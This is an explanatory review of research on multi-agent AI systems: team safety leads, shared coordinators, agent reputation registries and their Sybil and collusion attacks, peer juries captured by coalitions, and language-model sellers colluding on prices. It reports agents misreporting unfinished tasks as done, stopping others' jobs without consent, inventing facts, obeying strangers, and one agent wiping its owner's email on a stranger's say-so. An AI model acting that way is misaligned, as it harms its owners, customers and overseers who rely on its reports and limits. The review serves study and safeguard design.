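The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. Naming a lead seems to work mainly by ensuring that somebody checks the program and acts on the result, while the written specification seems to make every agent more cautious. Only the combination of lead and specification worked reliably, since the lead alone had uneven effects on two of the five models. The average gain from group chat was small enough to be due to chance.

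Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Having programmers review each other's work did not close it either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. When every agent has the same obligation, each may assume that another will meet it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly found that agents with fixed roles often kept to those roles when they should have asked for clarification.

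The explanation is less certain than the effect of the intervention. A language model judged from the transcripts what each agent had done, and it already knew the program's final results. Testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap in the news task for only one model. The study also covered only Claude models. But the lead and the specification together also brought teams closer to single agents in the news task, and an independent ethics lead improved Opus 4.1 teams' consulting proposals.

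These results show the effect of obligation without enforcement. The safety lead faced no penalty for neglecting its duty, had no track record and would never work with the same team again. When agents already share a goal, telling them whose job something is can be enough to get it done, though a selfish agent would still need a reason to do it.

### One agent each or one for everyone

Agents often work for different people who share something, such as a calendar or a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. The table gives results for three of the four settings as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could message each other.

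| | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, groups of 4 to 16 users ordered food or booked travel together, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the team did.

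In the computing setting, agents working for different researchers shared an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. Larger teams had a greater share of agents that did nothing. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, probably because an agent had at least set priorities.

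A team lead also supplied those priorities. This extra agent, which had no jobs of its own, improved the Claude teams' results at every team size, even when it could only give advice. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. In the queue for merging code, however, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they all knew the order of priority, so the benefit there came from shared knowledge of the priorities rather than the lead's authority.

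Results from the clinic also support the use of shared records. Each patient had an agent, and the agents could read shared patient notes. For four of the five models, teams that had the notes but could not send messages did at least as well as teams that had both. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without messages and 69.5 per cent with them. In the computing setting, which had no such notes, Opus 5 teams without messages achieved only 7 per cent of the best possible outcome.

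Information alone did not get patients an appointment. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The most effective remedy was to instruct every agent not to pass an urgent patient on to an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 teams 91.8 per cent, more than their coordinators. Here a duty given to everyone did work, perhaps because each agent had its own patient and could not leave the task to another.

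In the group orders, having a lead did not help. Other agents had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before reading it. When the researchers reran failed episodes with Opus 5, 46 per cent succeeded with no change and 47 per cent when only a lead could check out. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 per cent.

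Each episode was the agents' only meeting. An agent that stopped another user's job could not lose that user's help the next night, and one that invented facts about a person, as happened in more than half of the Claude teams' group orders, gained no bad reputation. Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether the same teams would do better with a shared history. They note that people whose agents happen to meet in a shared workspace cannot count on having a lead, and may not want to entrust all their requests to one coordinator. Strangers' agents then need another way to judge whom to rely on.

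## Reputation systems built for deployed AI agents, and attacks on them

A public record of how agents behave would let an agent look up a stranger's agent before dealing with it. Developers built two such records in 2026. ERC-8004 is an open register in which anyone can list or rate an agent, and Cairn is a central service that turns agents' reviews into scores.

### A public register of agents

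ERC-8004 stores its records on blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can rewrite them. It started on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and spread to two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, within days. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), existing protocols let agents exchange messages and payments but do not establish whether they should trust each other. ERC-8004 is meant to fill that gap with three registries.

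The identity registry gives each agent a permanently numbered token, which its owner can sell or give away. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach its services. In the reputation registry, a client rates an agent by posting a number and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as uptime. The software rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner and operators, though an owner can get around this by opening another account. A client can revoke a rating, but the record of it remains. Clients can optionally attach proof that they paid for a job.

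The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker could repeat the job with its own money at stake, supply a cryptographic proof, or use hardware that attests to which program ran. This registry would come closest to the deposits and configuration binding discussed earlier. But Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on any of the three blockchains by 13 May 2026, so buyers could rely only on names and ratings.

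Because owners can transfer the tokens, ERC-8004 also creates a market in names like the one Tadelis modelled. Sales in his model had to be private, whereas the ledger records every transfer of a token, so a careful customer could discount ratings earned under a previous owner. But an owner could sell the secret key to the account that holds the token, and the ledger would not record the sale. An owner can also replace the model behind a service address without changing the register.

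Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating up to 13 May. The table shows their main results as percentages, except in the first and last rows.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description file | 29.3 | 83.3 | 26.9 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely false accounts | 73.5 | 59.2 | 90.6 |
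| Rated agents whose displayed rating they affected | 26.4 | 81.4 | 96.2 |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once theirs are removed | 15.8 | 77.9 | 86.8 |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | \$0.055 | \$0.0042 | \$0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents offered a service that anyone could use. Many of the rest were placeholders that owners had created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions produced 15,607 agents, nearly half the agents on that chain, and a single transaction produced 182. The top 1 per cent of accounts owned more than half of the agents on Ethereum and Base. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1 per cent owned only 12 per cent, but one person can hold many accounts, so the lower share doesn't prove that more people were involved.

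Xiong and colleagues conclude that the ratings cannot serve as a signal of trust. Clients measure different things on different scales, so their numbers are not comparable. A single extreme rating can also distort the combined score. If nine clients post 90 and a tenth posts −9,000, a plain average falls from 90 to −819. Few ratings refer to a job that anyone can verify. Faking a reputation costs a few cents at most, far less than under the personalised scores of Ramji and colleagues.

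The flags indicate coordinated behaviour, which is not always fraud. A company testing its own agents from many accounts might look much the same. But even if some flags are wrong, a buyer on Base could learn almost nothing from the ratings. Ratings on Ethereum were more useful than its share of flagged reviewers suggests. Those reviewers had rated relatively few of the agents, and 84 per cent of rated agents had at least one rating from an unflagged reviewer. A buyer there could ignore the flagged reviewers and still have ratings to read, though these might not come from real customers.

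### Scores that fade

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* describes Cairn, a reputation system designed to limit the damage any one rating can do. An agent can check the score of a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and submit a rating afterwards. Ratings run from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and each has a weight, normally 1 if the rater used the service and 0.5 if it only inspected it. Cairn also merges trivial variants of the same web address, so that ratings of one service aren't scattered over several entries.

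In theory, customers who gain nothing by reporting may not bother, so Cairn's designers wrote an add-on for Claude Code that has a small language model automatically rate each search or tool call. The model has to read part of the result, which could contain text written to manipulate it, and its instructions are to give any such attempt a 0.

The score comes from two running totals, α and β, which both start at 1. A rating *s* with weight *w* adds *ws* to α and *w*(1 − *s*) to β. Cairn then calculates the average rating μ, the amount of evidence *n* and its confidence *c*:

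μ = α/(α + β), *n* = α + β − 2, *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3).

The published score is

*c*μ + (1 − *c*)/2.

An agent without ratings has *c* = 0 and scores 0.5. If its first customer rates it 0, β rises to 2, which makes μ 1/3 and *c* 1/4, and the score falls only to 0.458. A single malicious rating therefore does little harm, unlike in ERC-8004.

Old ratings also lose influence, because the amounts by which α and β exceed 1 halve every three days. If a translation agent gets ten perfect ratings in one day and then no more, those amounts fall to a quarter of their size after six days.

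| Days since the ratings | α | β | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

By the ninth day, its confidence is below 0.3, and Cairn leaves it out of recommendations. This limits the harm when an operator swaps the model behind a trusted name, because the old model's ratings soon stop counting.

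Bad ratings fade just as quickly, however, so the short half-life that keeps the information current also weakens the deterrent. An agent with ten ratings of 0 scores 0.18 at first and 0.44 nine days later, not far below a newcomer's 0.5. A cheat can therefore stop work for a couple of weeks and return with a nearly clean record, without changing its name.

A rating's weight depends on the strength of the evidence, regardless of the job's value. An agent that has earned ten perfect ratings on small jobs could cheat ten customers on large ones the same day before its score fell back to 0.5. This is the speed washing that Hu and colleagues describe. The limit on a single rating also doesn't stop someone with many accounts from giving a new agent ten perfect ratings, which would give it a score of 0.82. Cairn's designers acknowledge that such Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

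### Liars, slanderers and cheats in disguise

The designers tested the scoring formula in a simulation, with a slightly more cautious setting for confidence. In each interaction, one agent chose another, received a right or wrong answer and rated it. The table describes four kinds of dishonest agent and the results over 100 runs.

| Attack | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Always answers wrongly but rates others truthfully | Cairn identified nearly all liars, unless callers avoided agents with low scores |
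| Slander | Answers wrongly and rates everyone 0 | Almost no honest agents were misjudged while slanderers were a minority, but nearly all were as slanderers approached half |
| Collusion | Answers correctly and gives a 1 only within its own group, and rates outsiders 0 | Cairn detected the groups while they were a minority, then detection collapsed |
| Camouflage | Answers correctly for a while, then always wrongly | Cairn detected 95 per cent by the end of the run and the rest in longer runs |

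Agents that made honest mistakes ended with scores within 0.017 of their true accuracy, on average. A Cairn score is therefore close to the chance that an agent will get its next job right, provided that most raters are truthful, the agent receives enough ratings, and its behaviour doesn't change.

The exception for liars depends on how callers use the scores. The designers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct and equals 1 when both are perfect. F1 was 1.00 when callers chose agents at random and 0.94 when they chose higher-scoring agents more often. When callers used only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, F1 fell to 0.07. Liars no longer received requests, so nobody rated them and the earlier evidence against them faded.

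The strict rule may still protect callers, because a lying agent that nobody calls does no harm. But it also shuts out newcomers, because an agent needs more than one full rating to reach a confidence of 0.2. Keeping the record useful is a social dilemma, because each caller does best to avoid doubtful agents, yet all callers rely on someone trying them. The camouflaged agents show how relying on such trials can harm callers. After Cairn caught these agents, they received few requests until their bad ratings faded. They then cheated new callers, and Cairn caught them again.

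All the simulated agents followed fixed rules, so none could behave better to protect its score. The simulation therefore tests whether Cairn provides accurate information, but not whether it deters bad behavior.

When Cairn was evaluated, it held only 933 real ratings, covering 218 tools and data sources. An agent can describe a task and ask Cairn what others have used for it. The service that had done the job appeared among the top five suggestions 65 per cent of the time. For services with mostly negative ratings, the figure fell to 34 per cent, because complaints resemble the task description less closely than reports of success do. An agent that finds no warning about a service therefore can't assume that nobody has complained about it.

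### Popularity and quality on Moltbook

Few studies have measured whether agents' ratings of one another predict anything useful. Cairn's designers tested this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters for qualities such as reasoning and good faith. They compared these ratings with the agents' karma, the site's own measure of standing.

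Karma and comment quality were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The agents with the worst comments had a median karma of 117, and those with the best had 116. Three comments are only a rough measure of an agent's quality, which would weaken any correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

A second model, Claude Sonnet, re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings largely matched the first model's (a correlation of 0.85). The results therefore don't depend on one model alone, though both models could share the same biases. The test also covers only comments. An agent that writes thoughtful posts may be a careless translator, and nobody on Moltbook was choosing a supplier when they voted. The test does show that a purchasing agent should not use karma as a substitute for a record of completed work.

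### Lasting memories and strangers' requests

An agent's own memory can also affect whether it deserves trust. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents lasting memories, email accounts and access to shared chat servers in February 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could talk to it too. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

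The agents' memories were text files containing long-term notes, daily logs and operating instructions. The agents could edit all of these files, and the software inserted the instructions into the prompt on every turn. A stranger who persuaded an agent to change a file could thus influence how it later served its owner.

In one case, a researcher named Natalie asked an agent named Ash to keep secret a made-up password she had emailed it. Ash agreed, within limits, but later revealed that the secret existed. Natalie then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages and eventually proposed resetting its whole email program, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved this twice, though she was not Ash's owner and had no authority to do so. Ash then carried out the reset and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

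In Singh's terms, Ash had made a commitment to a stranger and tried to discharge it in a way that harmed its owner. Ash remembered its promise but, like some of the models that Wei and colleagues tested, misjudged whose permission it needed.

Other agents obeyed unauthorised strangers, disclosed sensitive information, or were fooled by impersonators. Agents also passed unsafe practices and libellous claims to one another. Several reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A record built from such reports would be wrong even if nobody had tampered with it, and gossip would spread the error.

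Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their cases show what can happen but not how often. They also ignored the software's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people access to an agent's chat channels. They had no comparison group of agents without memories, which might have obeyed strangers just as readily. A lasting memory does, however, allow one bad conversation to keep affecting an agent after the conversation ends.

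### Juries of agents

Cairn and ERC-8004 collect opinions about agents but leave it to each reader to act on them. Agents can also judge accusations and impose penalties together. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), Google DeepMind tested such a system in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026. One hundred agents, most running Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and built a shared library of proofs. The conjectures were written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs.

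The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Without any means of governing themselves, the agents built up a library in which 44 to 50 per cent of the proofs were fraudulent. In the tested runs with governance, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and penalised no honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other.

Mathematics probably made this easier, since jurors could settle a disputed proof by running a program, which would not work for a dispute over a careless translation.

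The system failed when dishonest agents coordinated, because a coalition of about half the agents could take over the peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. Larger juries protect against a smaller coalition but not against one of that size. Suppose a jury of five is drawn at random from 100 agents and decides by majority. If 30 of the agents belong to the coalition, it controls about 16 per cent of juries, and with fifteen jurors that falls below 5 per cent. If 50 agents belong to the coalition, it controls half of all juries, whatever their size. Each honest agent it expels increases its share of the remaining agents, and so its chance of controlling the next jury.

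Cairn's scores failed at about the same point, when slanderers or colluders approached half of the raters. Both systems need an honest majority, which is harder to get when identities are cheap. On all three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, more than half of the reviewers were already suspect. If agents drew juries from such a register, an attacker could buy a majority for very little.

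Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted the coalition better than peer juries did, but this leaves open who appoints them and what happens if they are dishonest. A shared record also lets one dishonest keeper mislead everybody at once. *Guardrails Between Agents* includes a simulation of this problem, in which the organisation that hosts the central record also cheats. By design, complaints against the host's own agents failed and its false reports about other agents succeeded.

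Publishing more about the enforcers' work may not help. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) found that attacks on the enforcers did more damage to the group when agents could see all monitoring decisions, including punishments. Agents could then see misconduct and failures of oversight as well as penalties, and they may have copied the misconduct, as agents in Chen's experiment copied the generosity they saw. However, the study could not separate the effect of watching other agents from that of watching the enforcers.

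### Conditions for a working reputation system

A reputation deters cheating only if several conditions hold at once. The table lists six, with evidence from these systems and the most relevant earlier experiments.

| Condition | Evidence that it can be met | Evidence that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | ERC-8004 gives each agent a permanent number | Owners can sell the number or change the model behind it, and at most 15 per cent of agents on any of the blockchains had a live service (Xiong and colleagues) |
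| Accurate attribution | Cairn merges different addresses for the same service | ERC-8004 does not require ratings to refer to a real job; people impersonated others to agents (Shapira and colleagues) |
| Honest reports | Cairn's scores were accurate in simulations with an honest majority | Between 59 and 91 per cent of ERC-8004 reviewers looked like false accounts; some agents reported unfinished work as done |
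| Costly re-entry | Personalised scores made fake sellers expensive in the simulation by Ramji and colleagues | Faking an ERC-8004 reputation costs cents or less; bad scores on Cairn largely fade within two weeks |
| A future worth protecting | In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, most models helped when they expected the game to continue | Most of those models stopped helping when they knew the last round; most agents on ERC-8004 have no customers to lose |
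| Independent judges | Independent and "police" juries resisted takeover better than peer juries (EconoTimes) | A coalition of about half the agents captured peer juries; ERC-8004's validation registry was not in use by May 2026 |

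## When cooperation among agents harms everyone else

Competition protects customers because each seller can gain by charging less than its rivals. Sellers that all keep their prices high have solved a social dilemma among themselves, but their customers pay more as a result. The memory and repeated meetings that let two proofreaders help each other also let two sellers keep their prices high.

### Undercutting and retaliation

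Suppose two agents sell identical translations that each cost 10 in computing. Ten customers arrive each day, each willing to pay up to 20. They choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Prices are whole numbers.

If both agents charge 20, each sells five translations and earns 50 a day. An agent that cuts its price to 19 sells all ten and earns 90, while its rival earns nothing. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to 12, where each earns 10 and neither gains by cutting further.

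Now suppose that another day follows with probability δ, and that both agents charge 12 forever after any cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove for a similar market that high prices are then sustainable if, for both sellers,

δ ≥ (undercutting profit − collusive profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit).

The threshold here is (90 − 50)/(90 − 10) = 1/2, the same as in the proofreading game. At δ = 0.8, an agent can expect 250 in total if it keeps its price at 20 and 130 if it undercuts.

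The proofreaders' help created value, but the sellers' restraint only moves money from customers to sellers. At a price of 20 instead of 12, the sellers together earn 80 more a day, all of it paid by their ten customers. Where high prices drive some customers away, value is lost as well.

Retaliation works only if the rival notices the price cut and still knows about it when it sets its next price. If that happens with probability ρ, the condition in this example becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.25, δ must be at least 0.8. At ρ = 0, retaliation cannot deter a price cut, however likely another round is.

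### Programs that learned to collude

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs could learn to do this. The programs used Q-learning, which means each kept a table that estimated how profitable each price would be in each situation and updated it by trial and error. The situation was just the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round, so one round of memory was enough for collusion.

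The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it temporarily, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This is more forgiving than grim trigger. According to Keppo and colleagues, the programs colluded less when they gave less weight to future profits.

Such programs need very long training and a familiar opponent to collude. *Sticky Collusion* cites research in which Q-learning sellers stopped colluding when they faced a new rival, because each had fitted its strategy to the rival it trained with. Pricing software in real markets may have similar effects. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted such software, but not when only one did.

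### Sellers built on language models

A language model can set prices in a market without being trained on that market first. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. Pairs of GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 rounds, and in each round they saw the last 100 rounds and their own notes from the round before. They charged more than the competitive price under two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the game and replaced a seller's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The seller raised its prices, which is direct evidence that collusion can work through an agent's memory.

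The effect varies between models. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs under one prompt and 29 per cent under the other, which included a reminder to sellers that lower prices usually sell more.

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' concern for the future by prompting some to give profit one round later 95 per cent of the weight of current profit, and others to give it none. Most sellers saw up to 100 past rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs with a small DeepSeek model. The paper compares every result with the competitive price for two sellers, about \$1.47, although the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The last column corrects for this using the paper's demand formula.

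| Sellers | Average price | Excess over competitive price for two sellers | Excess over competitive price for actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both valuing the future | \$1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Two, neither valuing the future | \$1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Two, only one valuing the future | \$1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two valuing the future, one unable to see the other's past prices | \$1.58 | 7% | 7% |
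| Three, all valuing the future | \$2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four, all valuing the future | \$1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five, all valuing the future | \$1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Removing concern for the future removed the whole excess, even though the sellers could still see the past. In several earlier experiments, models hardly responded to the stated chance of another round. These sellers may have responded because the prompt directly stated how much future profit was worth.

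The researchers conclude that collusion does not survive with five sellers. The sellers' prices never settled, but the last column suggests that customers were still overpaying. Customers also overpaid when sellers differed in ability. When a model less than half the size replaced one of two sellers, prices stayed 21 per cent above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

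*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) kept the sellers' goal the same and changed what they could see. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. So did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary of how each price had performed, and doing both lowered the excess further. Shortening the round-by-round history did not lower prices. These effect sizes are rough, since each condition had five runs and results varied widely, but the pattern makes sense because a seller can spot a price cut and retaliate after seeing only a few rounds, whereas a summary hides the order of events.

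In Anthropic's August 2026 game, three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Without direct communication, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not say how high the matched prices were. Sellers with equal costs and similar goods would also charge equal prices under fierce competition, so the agreed floors are stronger evidence of collusion.

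### Whether short-lived sellers are safer

One could take all this as an argument for keeping agents short-lived and separate. A seller that forgets each day's prices cannot punish a rival for cutting its price the day before, and a seller that will not exist tomorrow has nothing to gain by keeping its price high today. On this view, disposability is a safeguard, because the memories and lasting names that help agents cooperate would also help them form a cartel.

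The best evidence for this comes from *Sticky Collusion*, although its main experiment did not involve prices. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule that required complete logs, which were too long to send, so every approval broke the rule. But approvals usually earned a reward. Agents with full memories kept colluding after the reward stopped, but wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in all 45 pairs, across three models.

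The wipe had to be complete. Deleting just one part of the memory (past messages, private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts) left collusion in place in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. The wipe also had to be repeated if the reward continued. Within five rounds of a full wipe, collusion was back in all 15 DeepSeek pairs, 4 of 15 Gemini pairs and 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs. Replacing only one agent was less effective, and collusion returned in 13 of 15 Gemini runs and 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs. An operator who resets agents once a month, or replaces only the agent caught colluding, should therefore expect collusion to return.

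Markets pose a further problem because much of the relevant memory lies outside the agents, so erasing the agents' own memories may not change the price they had settled on. In a small trial in *Sticky Collusion*, five sellers with wiped memories read the public record of past trades and kept asking the same price for ten simulated hours. But no seller in that market could gain by undercutting, so the trial provides little evidence on whether a public record can sustain collusion when undercutting is profitable.

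Price matching can make retaliation unnecessary. Suppose the translation agents can see each other's listings and change their prices before the next customer arrives. If one cuts from 20 to 19 and the other matches it at once, each earns 45 instead of 50. Cutting the price therefore always lowers an agent's own earnings, so neither agent needs to remember anything or expect to be running tomorrow. An operator could start a fresh instance every hour and tell it to match the lowest listing. The public listings in Anthropic's game would provide enough information to do this.

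Bichler and colleagues report a run in which one seller was a very simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. The other seller, a language model, began matching its price in the third round. Both made sales whenever their prices tied, so the program kept raising its price, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum. This is a single run, but it shows that one of the two sellers may need very little memory for prices to rise this way.

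Sellers without a history do not necessarily start at a competitive price. In another trial in *Sticky Collusion*, new GPT-6-Luna sellers replaced the colluding ones and opened above the price that would have maximised their joint profit, so the replacement ended the collusion by raising prices.

The opposing argument is that disposability also removes accountability, which is in line with Anthropic's point that agents have no reputation to lose. If a seller leaves no trace, a competition authority cannot establish what it did or whom to fine. The authority may not even know how many independent sellers there are, since one operator can open five accounts and appear to be five competitors.

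Garra gives some evidence that penalties can work on sellers that persist. In seven runs with the prompt that had led to the highest prices, sellers charged \$1.73 on average. A hidden regulator then deducted damages that grew with each seller's accumulated overcharges. The average price fell to \$1.51, close to the competitive \$1.47, even though the sellers saw only their reduced profits. They could learn from the penalty only because they kept a record of past profits. A new instance each round, without that record, would have paid the same damages but could not have learned from them.

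But the agent's operator could have learned. Accountability needs a lasting record of who ran which agent and what it charged, but the agent itself doesn't need access to that record. A marketplace could therefore limit what sellers remember about their rivals while keeping full records for customers and regulators. It would have to impose the limit, because sellers earn more with long memories and their operators have no reason to give up that advantage.

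### Designs that might separate the two

Buyers need to know how well a seller has performed, but sellers don't need live data on their rivals' prices, so Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms give pricing agents delayed or aggregated market data. The US Department of Justice took a similar approach in its settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' non-public data in pricing software. The experiments support the idea only in part. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their experiments with GPT-5-mini, denying one seller access to the other's past prices reduced the excess only from 57 to 42 per cent.

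Restricting price data also hurts customers, who use public prices to compare sellers. If a platform shows prices only to customers, a seller can open a customer account to see them. A seller also may not need to see its rivals' prices. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a seller that could not see its rival's prices inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it earned 71 per cent of the profits late in the run.

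Records open to outsiders would at least let an authority reconstruct what happened. Bichler and colleagues propose logging the model version, the prompt, the contents of memory, the data each seller saw, its prices and any human intervention. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and concluded that monitoring the sellers' written reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. None of these experiments tested whether sellers collude less when outsiders can read their logs. If rivals can also read the logs, retaliation could become easier.

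The easiest remedy is to tell sellers not to collude, but studies have found conflicting results. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, such an instruction brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost. In Garra's, a warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average price only from \$1.73 to \$1.58. Huang and colleagues found that warnings often failed when nothing in the environment enforced them. An operator that profits from high prices also has little reason to give such an instruction.

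Adding a third seller that priced at random had the largest effect in Garra's comparison, lowering the average price to \$1.33. Part of that drop came from ordinary competition, because adding a seller also lowered the competitive price to about \$1.38. The result still suggests that an independent seller can disrupt collusion without access to the others' memories or prompts.

Enforceable contracts could help a cartel more than memory does. An agent that undercuts its rival gains 40 on the first day, so a contract that makes it pay the rival more than 40 removes the temptation, as long as the rival keeps its price at 20. Two agents that exist for only a day could sign such a contract, so keeping agents short-lived would not prevent this kind of collusion.

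Such a contract has a weakness that silent retaliation lacks, because whoever enforces it must be able to read it. A platform could refuse to enforce clauses that fix prices between competitors, while still enforcing those that hold a payment until a translation arrives. A regulator could inspect the clauses before they took effect. But a contract on a public blockchain might pay out automatically even if everyone could read it, so the regulator would also need power over the parties or the program.

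None of these experiments tested contracts that regulators can read. The closest evidence comes from a simulated market, cited in *Sticky Collusion*, in which a ban on collusion was unreliable when it was written in the prompt but worked when the system enforced it.
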